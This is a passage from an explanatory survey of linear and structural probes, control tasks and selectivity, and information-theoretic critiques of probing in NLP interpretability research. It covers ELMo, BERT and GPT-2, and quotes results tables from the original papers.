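Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes to test each layer of six networks separately on seventeen tasks, and compared the results with those from GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. Some results for ELMo and BERT-large appear below. Great-grandparent labels name the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree. Preposition function is the kind of meaning a preposition contributes, such as time or place. Event factuality is a rating of whether an event in the text really happened, and the probe's predictions are scored by their correlation with human ratings.

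| Task (score × 100) | GloVe | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 | BERT-large, best layer | BERT-large, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.5 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 (layers 13 and 14) | 92.6 |
| Supertags | 71.6 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 (layer 16) | 87.7 |
| Great-grandparent | 41.2 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 67.9 (layer 16) | 58.0 |
| Preposition function | 51.5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 90.1 (layer 16) | 78.7 |
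| Event factuality | 49.7 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 76.3 (layer 19) | 72.7 |

In ELMo, probes scored highest on the first recurrent layer for most tasks, and in the transformers the best layer was usually near the middle. The best layers for each task in BERT-large roughly follow the pipeline order, with part of speech first and event factuality last. But the part-of-speech score stayed between 95.6 and 96.7 from layer 4 to layer 20. A linear probe can therefore recover the part-of-speech tag from most of the network, and the choice of best layer depends on differences of a few tenths of a point.

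Liu and colleagues proposed that the upper layers specialise in the network's training task at the expense of general information. To test this, they trained new classifiers to predict the next and previous words from each layer of ELMo. In the LSTM versions, higher layers were generally better at predicting words and worse on the probing tasks. The transformer version showed no steady trend, although its top layer was the best at predicting words.

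On this account, the upper layers contain some semantic information because it helps predict words, not because they are reserved for meaning. Specialisation is probably not the whole explanation for LSTMs, for two reasons. Zhang and Bowman had found that the first layer did better even in untrained ones, and Hewitt and Liang later found that, for part of speech, probes on ELMo's second layer had higher selectivity.

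Liu and colleagues also probed an ELMo with entirely random weights. Averaged over nine tasks, its first recurrent layer scored 39.3, compared with 60.6 for GloVe and 79.1 for trained ELMo. A mixture of the random model's layers scored 54.4, still below GloVe. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM had come much closer to a trained one, probably in part because they used an MLP probe, which can memorise combinations of words that a linear probe cannot separate.

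The amount of training text also mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture as a language model on the Penn Treebank alone, its recurrent layers scored 65.9 and 65.8, slightly below the 66.5 of its context-free layer of word vectors. After training on a far larger corpus of 800 million words, the first recurrent layer scored almost 15 points above the context-free one.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether low scores came from missing information or from a probe too simple to extract it. They replaced the linear probe on ELMo with either an MLP or a small LSTM followed by a linear layer, giving the two nearly the same number of adjustable weights. Only the LSTM can use information from other words' vectors.

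In detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the MLP 47.5 and the LSTM 48.9. The MLP did almost as well as the LSTM, so the information was probably already in each word's vector, in a form that a linear probe could not extract. For great-grandparent labels, the linear probe scored 67.5, the MLP 78.8 and the LSTM 85.0. The LSTM's clear advantage here suggests that some of the necessary information was missing from the word's own vector. The comparison varies probe capacity and measures the effect, but it does not show how much of the MLP's improvement came from memorisation.

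### Syntax trees as distances

An edge probe for dependencies labels the relation between two words that annotators have already linked. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the vectors also encode which words are linked, so that the tree could be rebuilt from them.

In the dependency tree of *Soon she was running the office*, *running* is at the top. *Soon*, *she*, *was* and *office* depend on it, and *the* depends on *office*. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so *she* is one link from *running*, two from *office* and three from *the*. If all the distances are known, joining the words at distance one gives the tree, except for the direction of the links.

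The structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, that turns the difference between two vectors into a predicted tree distance:

d(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between this sum and the true tree distance over all pairs of words in the Penn Treebank's training sentences.

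Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it worked better in practice. A small example shows why squared distances suit trees. Suppose *running* is at the origin and every link is one unit long and at right angles to all the others. Then *she* is one unit from *running* along the first direction, *office* is one unit from *running* along the second, and *the* is one unit from *office* along the third. The path from *she* to *the* has three perpendicular steps of length one, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is three, which equals the tree distance. The ordinary distance would be about 1.73.

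To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. They measured the share of the true links that this tree contained, ignoring direction and punctuation. A second probe of the same kind predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of Bh. The shallower of two linked words is the head, and the shallowest word in the sentence is the root.

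| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, context-free layer | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Average of context-free vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's context-free layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

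The context-free vectors did worse than linking each word to the next, so the probe could not parse from word identity alone. The untrained LSTM did much better, but its trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. ELMo's first recurrent layer scored 17.2 points higher than this LSTM, which had the same size and word vectors, so training had made the distances between ELMo's vectors follow syntax trees much more closely. BERT-large's 22.7-point lead over the untrained LSTM is harder to interpret, because BERT also has a different architecture and word vectors.

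A full-size B for vectors of 1,024 numbers has more than a million adjustable weights, about as many as the MLP probes of the time, although it can use them only to define a distance. Hewitt and Manning reduced the number of weights by giving B fewer rows, and found no improvement beyond 64 or 128 rows. A probe with 64 rows has about 65,000 weights and can find the trees using only a small part of the space.

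In their abstract, Hewitt and Manning call the results evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the geometry of the vectors. They tested for entire trees, but the trees they recovered contained errors. With 82.5% of links correct, about three of the nineteen links in a twenty-word sentence would be wrong. They also write that the transformations exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines", although their scores show only a difference of degree, with almost 60% of links correct for the untrained LSTM.

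In the discussion they are more careful, noting that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse better and that their study tests only one strict hypothesis about how vectors might encode a tree. Later researchers questioned how much even this probe relies on syntax rather than on which words tend to occur together.

Hewitt's blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, has the same two tones. He writes in the introduction that ELMo and BERT "encode human-like parse trees" to a surprising extent. Later, he explains that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned a phenomenon. It tests only a "proxy question", whether the model encodes the phenomenon in a form that this probe can extract.

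### How later authors summarised the findings

Some of the strong wording in later summaries therefore came from the original papers. Liu and colleagues stated as a general rule that if a simple model can predict a property from the vectors, "we can reasonably conclude" that the vectors encode it. The abstracts included the claims about pipelines and trees but omitted most of the limits on those claims.

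Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*. They wrote that BERT encodes semantic roles and relations "since this information can be detected with probing classifiers", which treats detection as proof of encoding. In a later passage on limitations, however, they quoted Tenney, Das and Pavlick's warning about use. They also asked how far a result still depends on the original model when a more complex probe recovers more information.

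Other authors dropped the caveat about use and raised different objections. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, opened their abstract by saying that earlier work "has shown that its layers resemble the classical NLP pipeline". They then probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, found part-of-speech information spread over different parts of the network, and warned that the pipeline "might not be as neat as it seems". Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) wrote that recent work "has concluded" that the vectors encode many properties of syntax. They objected that such studies often cover only one language and one way of drawing syntax trees, a separate problem from what the probe itself learns.

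Some summaries treated a finding about where a probe succeeds as a claim about what the network does. In his thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) wrote that the pipeline result suggested that BERT's upper layers "derived complex semantic representations from simpler syntactic representations" in lower layers. This is a causal claim, which cannot be tested with mixing weights or cumulative scores. Li also called the structural probe's success "sufficient to demonstrate the existence of dependency trees" in the vectors, although he had explained in an earlier chapter that a high score may mean only that the probe is powerful and has learned the task.

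In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) inferred from a higher probe score that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge "non-linearly". They replaced the structural probe's distance with a curved one that has the same number of adjustable weights, and the share of correct links rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. In their conclusion, they softened the claim to "may be encoded".

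Probes with the same number of weights can still differ in capacity, however, and White and colleagues noted that selectivity, the usual check, does not apply to this task. They also noted that the new distance levels off for words far apart in the tree, so training concentrates on close pairs, which probably helps the probe find direct links. On the other measure, which is based on the ranking of all the distances in a sentence, the new probe scored highest in only two of the six languages.

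The pipeline account was still being cited in 2026. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) summarises the earlier work as having "roughly proposed that early layers processed syntax while later layers processed semantics". The paper studies the geometry of vectors in BERT, GPT-2 and newer models such as Llama and Qwen. It mentions the criticisms and offers its geometric method as a way around them. The word "processed" was already in Tenney, Das and Pavlick's results, where they wrote that BERT's part-of-speech tags were "processed earliest".

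## Control tasks and selectivity, 2019

Hewitt and Liang set out to measure how much of the task a probe could have memorised from its own labelled data, which comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not show. They gave every word type a random label and trained ordinary probes to predict these labels from ELMo's vectors. A popular kind of MLP probe learned the random labels almost as well as it learned real parts of speech.

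### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang require two things of a control task, which they call structure and randomness. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type, so *office* has the same label wherever it occurs. Randomness means that the label of each type comes from a separate random draw. Here is a control task for a language with eight words and five tags:

| Word type | Real tag | Control tag, drawn by lot |
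|---|---|---|
| soon | adverb | noun |
| she | pronoun | verb |
| was | verb | adverb |
| running | verb | verb |
| the | determiner | pronoun |
| a | determiner | noun |
| office | noun | determiner |
| play | noun or verb | pronoun |

The correct answers for *Soon she was running the office* are now noun, verb, adverb, verb, pronoun and determiner. *Running* has its real tag only by chance. *Play* is tagged as a pronoun in every sentence, whether it is really a noun or a verb.

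The control task's labels have nothing to do with language, so a network cannot have learned them while learning to predict words. A probe also cannot work out one word's label from another's. *The* and *a* have similar vectors and the same real tag, so a probe that has learned the tag of *the* has mostly learned the tag of *a*. In the control task, it has to recognise each word from its vector and store its label separately.

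To build the control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word type in the Penn Treebank one of the 45 tags. They drew the tags at random, in proportion to their frequency in the treebank, so that common tags would also be common in the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used a different design for dependency heads, because a rule such as "the head is the ninth word" cannot apply to a six-word sentence. They gave each word type one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. If *she* has the rule "first" and *the* has the rule "last", the control head of *she* in the example sentence is *Soon* and the control head of *the* is *office*. The resulting links rarely form a tree, but this does not matter because they also score each word's head separately in the real task.

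A probe that memorizes the label of every word in its training data still cannot score 100% on a control task, because some words in the test sentences never occur in training. Its maximum accuracy is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus whatever it gains by guessing on the rest.

Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

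The two accuracies come from two probes of the same design, trained separately on the same vectors with different labels. Hewitt and Liang wanted probes with high accuracy on the linguistic task and low accuracy on the control task, because such probes are less able to get their answers by memorising words.

### What the popular probes could memorise

Hewitt and Liang tested the probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo, using almost 40,000 training sentences from the treebank. The MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The bilinear probe is their simplest head-finding probe. The table's last three columns give results for probes with dropout, a common way of restraining a network during training, and for probes that Hewitt and Liang tuned by hand to be more selective. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

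| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 97.2 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 97.2 |
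| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 91.0 |
| Heads, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 90.5 |
| Heads, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 92.8 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP with one hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain on the real tags may come from its greater capacity and not from anything in ELMo. On dependency heads, the same kind of MLP learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real heads, so its selectivity was negative.

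Linear probes can also memorise, as one showed by scoring 71.2% on random tags, far above chance. Many researchers had chosen linear probes because they seemed too simple to learn much by themselves. The probe probably did not need to memorise most of the vocabulary, because accuracy is counted per token and a modest number of very common words makes up much of any English text.

The case for the bilinear probe is weaker than the paper's prose suggests. Hewitt and Liang write that the probe has a selectivity of 16.7 without any constraint, but their table lists 16.7 as the result with dropout and 6.6 as the result without it.

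### Limiting the probe's capacity

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make probes memorise less without losing accuracy on the linguistic task. Reducing the hidden layer of the simpler tagging MLP from 1,000 units to ten lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. They concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units were much larger than the task required.

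The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how much it can memorise. An MLP with ten hidden units and a linear probe that first reduces each vector to ten numbers both have about 10,700 weights, but the linear probe reached only 64.0% on the control task. Even the unrestricted linear probe, with over 46,000 weights, memorised less than the small MLP. The MLP memorises more because its hidden units are nonlinear, with a bend at zero.

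Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also raised selectivity at some settings, especially for heads. Using less training data raised selectivity for tagging. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 and then 400 sentences, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. A probe can apply what it learned about nouns to a noun that wasn't in its training data, but it can learn a word's random label only from an example of that word. For heads, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy on the real task too much to be useful.

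Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. It sets a random share of the numbers in a network to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout of 40% made both tagging MLPs slightly less selective. On heads, it made one MLP a little more selective and the other less selective. It greatly helped the bilinear probe, which became more selective with dropout than with the weight decay Hewitt and Liang had chosen for it. Stopping training early did little for selectivity on tagging but made the MLPs more selective on heads.

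Dropout probably failed with the tagging MLPs because it is meant to stop a network from fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new data. The random labels do recur. *Office* keeps its label in the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised the label generalises well by the usual standard. Hewitt and Liang make the broader point that closing the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe selective.

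They recommend linear and bilinear probes as the most selective, but acknowledge that an MLP may find information about syntax trees that a bilinear probe cannot. Their tuned results give this only modest support. After tuning, the MLP with two hidden layers led the bilinear probe by 1.8 points on heads, down from 4.9 before tuning, and the MLP with one hidden layer fell half a point behind the bilinear probe.

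Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten MLPs and ten linear probes on part-of-speech tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in front of another noun, as in *rental equipment*, where the treebank labels *rental* an adjective. But they often mislabeled singular proper nouns ending in *-s* as plural, as with *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLPs detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them, which the linear probes were less able to do. If so, the distinction the MLPs drew between singular and plural names came partly from the probes themselves rather than from ELMo's representations.

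### The layers of ELMo and the untrained network

Probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang tested another explanation, that a probe may find it easier to recognise the word from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. Knowing that a word is *play* narrows its tag to a few possibilities, and a little information about the context may be enough to choose among them.

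Hewitt and Liang trained the same probes on both ELMo layers and on an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's trained context-free vectors as input. Each control accuracy below is their part-of-speech accuracy minus the corresponding selectivity.

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
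| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1 leads by 0.6 points in accuracy and layer 2 by 5.4 points in selectivity. Layer 2 therefore supports nearly the same tagging accuracy, although words are harder to identify from it. This fits the explanation that layer 1's accuracy lead came from word identity, but does not prove it. In his blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

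Selectivity reverses the ranking but does not settle that question, because the second layer's entire advantage comes from its control accuracy being 6.0 points lower than the first layer's. A layer that merely retained less information about word identity would also gain selectivity, provided that its tagging accuracy fell more slowly than its control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across all probes, but for predicting dependency heads, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2).

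Control tasks also change how to interpret the untrained baseline. The MLP's tagging accuracy was 97.1% on the untrained LSTM and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone doesn't show that training added anything useful for tagging to that layer. However, the MLP learned random labels with 95.5% accuracy from the untrained vectors and only 88.2% from the second layer. The probe on the second layer tagged just as well with less access to word identities, so it must have relied on something else that the layer gained in training. Hewitt and Liang call this the emergent properties of the representation.

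The argument assumes that a probe relies on word identities in the real task roughly as much as the control task shows it can. Nobody can check this from the scores, but Zhang and Bowman's results with less training data suggest the same conclusion. For predicting heads, the argument is hardly needed because accuracy already distinguishes the networks. The bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM, 84.5% on the trained network's second layer and 89.7% on its first.

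Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) later tested the explanation more directly in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, by training probes to name the word that a vector represents. The probes were right 85.0% of the time on ELMo's context-free layer, 81.5% on the first recurrent layer and 72.9% on the second. So words are harder to recognise from the second layer, as Hewitt and Liang had supposed, but the results do not show how much this affects tagging.

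Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, removed the difference in the two layers' access to the word by giving a linear probe the word's context-free vector together with the vector from the layer under test. They then subtracted the performance of a second probe, which received the context-free vector and a row of zeros, from that of the first. The result, in bits, is how much the layer reduces the probe's uncertainty about the tag beyond the reduction from the context-free vector alone.

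In the usual comparison, which tests each layer on its own, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about English part-of-speech tags to the baseline, and the second added 0.16. When the word vector was also supplied, they added 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the first layer's lead in tagging had therefore come from information already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. For the labels of dependency links, the lead shrank only from 0.18 bits to 0.13, so the first layer does seem to have better information about those labels.

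Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in RoBERTa, a network built on BERT's design. Part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the higher layers when they probed each layer alone. When they also gave the probe the word vector, the information that depends on context lasted into much higher layers. Adding the word vector did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

### Whether memorising should count against a probe

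Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to control tasks. They argued that the structure requirement, under which a word always gets the same label, removes ambiguity. In English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger needs the context to decide which, but a control task gives it the same label every time. Combined with the random labels, they argued, this makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language.

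They point out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves it as well as anything can. The table returns the label that a word had in training and guesses the most common label for any new word. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test tokens with new types) × (error rate of always guessing the most common label)

Suppose 3% of the test tokens are new words and the most common label covers 13% of tokens. Guessing this label for the new words is wrong 87% of the time, so the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%. If 10% of the tokens are new, it scores 91.3%. The formula gives the ceiling that Hewitt and Liang described.

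The fact that a lookup table can solve a control task is a weak objection to using the task as a measure of memory. The table receives the word itself, while a probe receives a vector and has to work out which word it stands for. The table also has to store one label for every word in the training text, and Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of such a table a probe can hold. The point about ambiguity is more serious, because it means that a control task measures memory for single words and not for words in context.

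Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising probes for memorisation, since a large part of knowing a language is remembering its words. Whether memorisation is a problem depends on whether the language model or the probe did it. If ELMo has learned that *office* is a noun, its vector for *office* probably shares some feature with those of other nouns, and a selective probe can find this feature. But the probe can also learn that *office* is a noun from the treebank's labels, in which case its accuracy reflects its own training rather than ELMo's. Hewitt and Liang object only to this second kind of memorisation. Still, Pimentel and colleagues are right that a researcher who maximised selectivity alone would end up preferring probes that memorise poorly, and some linguistic facts have to be learned word by word. Hewitt and Liang also looked for high accuracy and were willing to accept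 a less selective MLP for predicting heads.

Pimentel and colleagues hold that the best probe is the most accurate one, so they interpret two of Hewitt and Liang's examples differently. In the first, they note that the MLP made fewer errors overall than the linear probe, despite its errors on names ending in *-s*, and infer that the linear probe is more misleading. In the second, an MLP showed no difference between the untrained LSTM and ELMo's second layer, and they argue that this is because the probe was too simple. They add that the linear probe's result shows at most that the information is easier to extract from ELMo than from the untrained LSTM.

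The first reply relies on a 0.1-point difference in accuracy, which is too small to show that either probe is more faithful to the network. Even if the second reply is correct, there is still a difference in ease of extraction, which is what most users of probes wanted to know about.

### A prompt in place of a probe

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised a different challenge in *Probing via Prompting*, which tried to do without a separate classifier. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next token from the ones before it, and turned each linguistic task into a text for it to continue. To get the part of speech of *running*, they would give GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word *running* and an end marker, then check which of a set of new label tokens it gave the highest probability of coming next.

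Written instructions worked badly with GPT-2, so they placed a learned prefix before the text. For part of speech, the prefix was equivalent to 200 extra tokens. They trained its vectors on labelled examples and kept GPT-2's own weights fixed. They compared this method with an MLP probe on a mixture of the layers and a linear probe on the last layer, and repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights. The control task again gave each word a random tag.

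| Method (accuracy, %) | Part of speech, trained GPT-2 | Part of speech, untrained | Control task, trained | Control task, untrained | Selectivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 |

On the untrained network, prompting did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58%. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the prefix learns very little of the task by itself. The control task on the trained network contradicts this check, because there prompting was the least selective of the three methods.

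Li and colleagues criticize the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a high control score. Hewitt and Liang infer this from the fact that control labels are random, so no network can have learned them beforehand. If they were right, the score should be about the same on any network. But it fell sharply for all three methods when the network was untrained, so it depends on the vectors as well as on the probe.

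The finding is sound, but it undermines one way of describing control tasks more than the method itself. Random labels ensure that the network does not already encode the answers, but words can still be easier to recognise in some networks than in others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers depends on such differences. A single control score therefore cannot be used as a measure of the probe alone.

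Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised more from the untrained LSTM than from ELMo, but Li and colleagues' probes memorised far less from the untrained GPT-2 than from the trained one. This is probably partly because the untrained LSTM kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. They also trained each probe for only one pass through the data, which leaves little time to memorise words from random vectors.

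The result on the untrained network also does not prove that prompting has little capacity, because a prefix works by steering the network's computation, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may keep the prefix from learning at all. They acknowledge that a learned prefix could pick up the task from its training data, and that they cannot yet explain why prompting performs so well on the trained network and so badly on the untrained one. A control accuracy of 74.48% is good evidence that a prefix and a trained GPT-2 together can learn a long list of arbitrary labels.

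Prompting also ordered the tasks differently across layers than probing did. For each task, Li and colleagues kept the 96 most important of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and removed the rest. The heads kept for semantic roles were in the lowest layers on average, followed by those for coreference, constituents, named entities and part of speech. With an MLP probe on the same network, part of speech was lowest and coreference highest, much like the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick had reported for BERT. Li and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about layers from any single method.

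They then reversed the procedure and removed the 96 attention heads that mattered most for each task, to measure how much worse GPT-2 predicted text. Its loss, where lower is better, was 3.42 when intact and 6.94 with 96 random heads removed. Removing the heads for named entities raised it to 7.64, those for part of speech to 7.21 and those for semantic roles to 7.04. Part of speech had the highest accuracy under prompting but ranked third of five in its effect on the loss. The removed heads may also have other functions, so these numbers only roughly indicate what GPT-2 uses.

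### What selectivity leaves unmeasured

The control task measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels when it can only memorize them. In the real task, the probe may use the same capacity for something else, or hardly use it. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore does not mean that ELMo contributed 26 points of the linear probe's 97.2 and memorization the other 71.2. Control accuracy is an even weaker guide to how much memorization contributes when the task is predicting heads. A lookup table can tag most words correctly, but no comparable table gives their heads, since the same word has its head in different places in different sentences. The MLP's 93.0% on the control rules shows that it can memorize a lot, but not whether memorization could have produced its 92.3% on real heads.

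Selectivity does not detect a probe's memory for combinations of words, such as *running* after *was*, because Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on only one word. Kunz and Kuhlmann used Zhang and Bowman's test with neighbouring words to show that BERT and ELMo vectors contain the information a probe would need to learn such combinations. From a single BERT vector, a small MLP correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, at the best layers. For words three places away, it was right 14.7% of the time. On BERT's context-free layer, the scores for neighbouring words were between about 6% and 12%.

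Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first rule out their context-only hypothesis, which holds that the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. Control tasks cannot rule it out. They think untrained networks and small probes cannot either, because nobody has proved how little capacity or data would prevent a probe from learning a task from neighbouring words. They prefer to say that vectors contain features that are more or less helpful for learning the task.

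This is a fair account of what control tasks miss, but the standard it sets may be impossible to meet, since a sufficiently powerful probe could always work out parts of speech and syntax trees from the words. The hypothesis fits the high accuracy on part of speech, where the nearest words usually determine the tag. It is a much weaker explanation for the small loss in performance that Tenney and colleagues found when the two words of a dependency were eight places apart, because the vectors quickly lose the identities of more distant words.

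Belinkov raises a more practical limit of control tasks. They suit properties of words, because words recur and a probe can memorise a label for each. Few sentences occur twice, so it is unclear what a probe should memorise in a control task for a property of whole sentences, such as syntax tree depth. The same difficulty arises whenever training and test data share no items. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) assigns random control values to sequences of words, and notes that memorising them does not help a probe when no training sequence recurs in the test set.

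Selectivity also has no natural threshold above which a probe's accuracy counts as evidence. Hewitt and Liang do not propose one, and selectivity changes with the number of labels, the amount of training data and the share of new words in the test set. Selectivity does not measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Later researchers measured this on the same control task by computing description lengths.

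Hewitt and Liang ran all their experiments on ELMo and English newspaper text, and most of them on a single layer. They did not test BERT, so their figures do not apply to the edge probes and structural probes that other researchers had trained on it. The check itself can be used on other models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original control task to part-of-speech tagging. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a similar check on large language models overturned the apparent success of six MLP probes, one of which had scored 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control.

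## The mutual-information objection and the replies to it, 2020 to 2021

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues, in the 2020 paper that also criticised control tasks, replied that there is no difference between the two. They treated a probe as a way to measure information in bits, so they preferred the most accurate probe. By the same reasoning, they proved that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself, which seems to make the measurement pointless.

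### Probing as a measurement in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a word's tag T before seeing anything else:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of words with tag t. Sixteen equally common tags would give 4 bits. The sixteen tags in the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used are not equally common and give 3.61 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice among twelve equally common tags. H(T|R) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has the representation R, and the mutual information is the difference:

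I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability of every tag given every possible vector. A probe assigns a probability to each tag, and its cross-entropy estimates H(T|R). The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigned to the correct tag.

Suppose that *play* is a verb in 60% of its uses and a noun in the other 40%, and that a probe can see only that the word is *play*. The remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits. A probe that gives the two tags probabilities of 60% and 40% has a cross-entropy of exactly 0.97 bits. A probe that gives the verb 90% has a cross-entropy of 1.42 bits, because it pays heavily whenever *play* is a noun. The excess of 0.45 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. In general:

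cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL

A probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(T|R), the uncertainty about the linguistic label T that remains once the representation R is known. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. The lower a probe's cross-entropy on new sentences, the tighter the bound. This holds whether the probe is linear or has a million weights, so Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to prefer simple probes.

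### The equal-information theorem

The theorem's one assumption is that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild. The possible sentences are infinite but can be listed one after another, while the possible vectors of real numbers cannot, so two vectors would be extremely unlikely to match exactly.

If all the vectors differ, each set of vectors belongs to only one sentence, and some function can turn the vectors back into the sentence. The proof then applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result which states that no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about something else. BERT computes the vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. The inverse function computes the sentence from the vectors, so the sentence cannot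 contain more than the vectors do. The two amounts must be equal:

I(T; sentence) = I(T; BERT's vectors)

If "encodes" is read in its weakest sense, that the information is present, the mutual-information argument shows that BERT encodes syntax without anyone having to train a probe. The same is true of almost any network. A BERT with random weights would normally produce distinct vectors too, so they would contain just as much information about syntax as the trained BERT's. Pimentel and colleagues called the search for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition of probing.

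Pimentel et al. (2020) also acknowledged the interpretation that BERT makes the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract. They recommended that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves. They noted that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough.

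### Control functions and the eleven-language study

To put their estimates in perspective, Pimentel and colleagues used control functions. A control task changes the labels and keeps the vectors, whereas a control function c changes the vectors and keeps the labels. Their main control function replaces BERT's vector for a word with the word's context-free vector from fastText, which builds word vectors partly from spelling. The gain is the information lost in this replacement:

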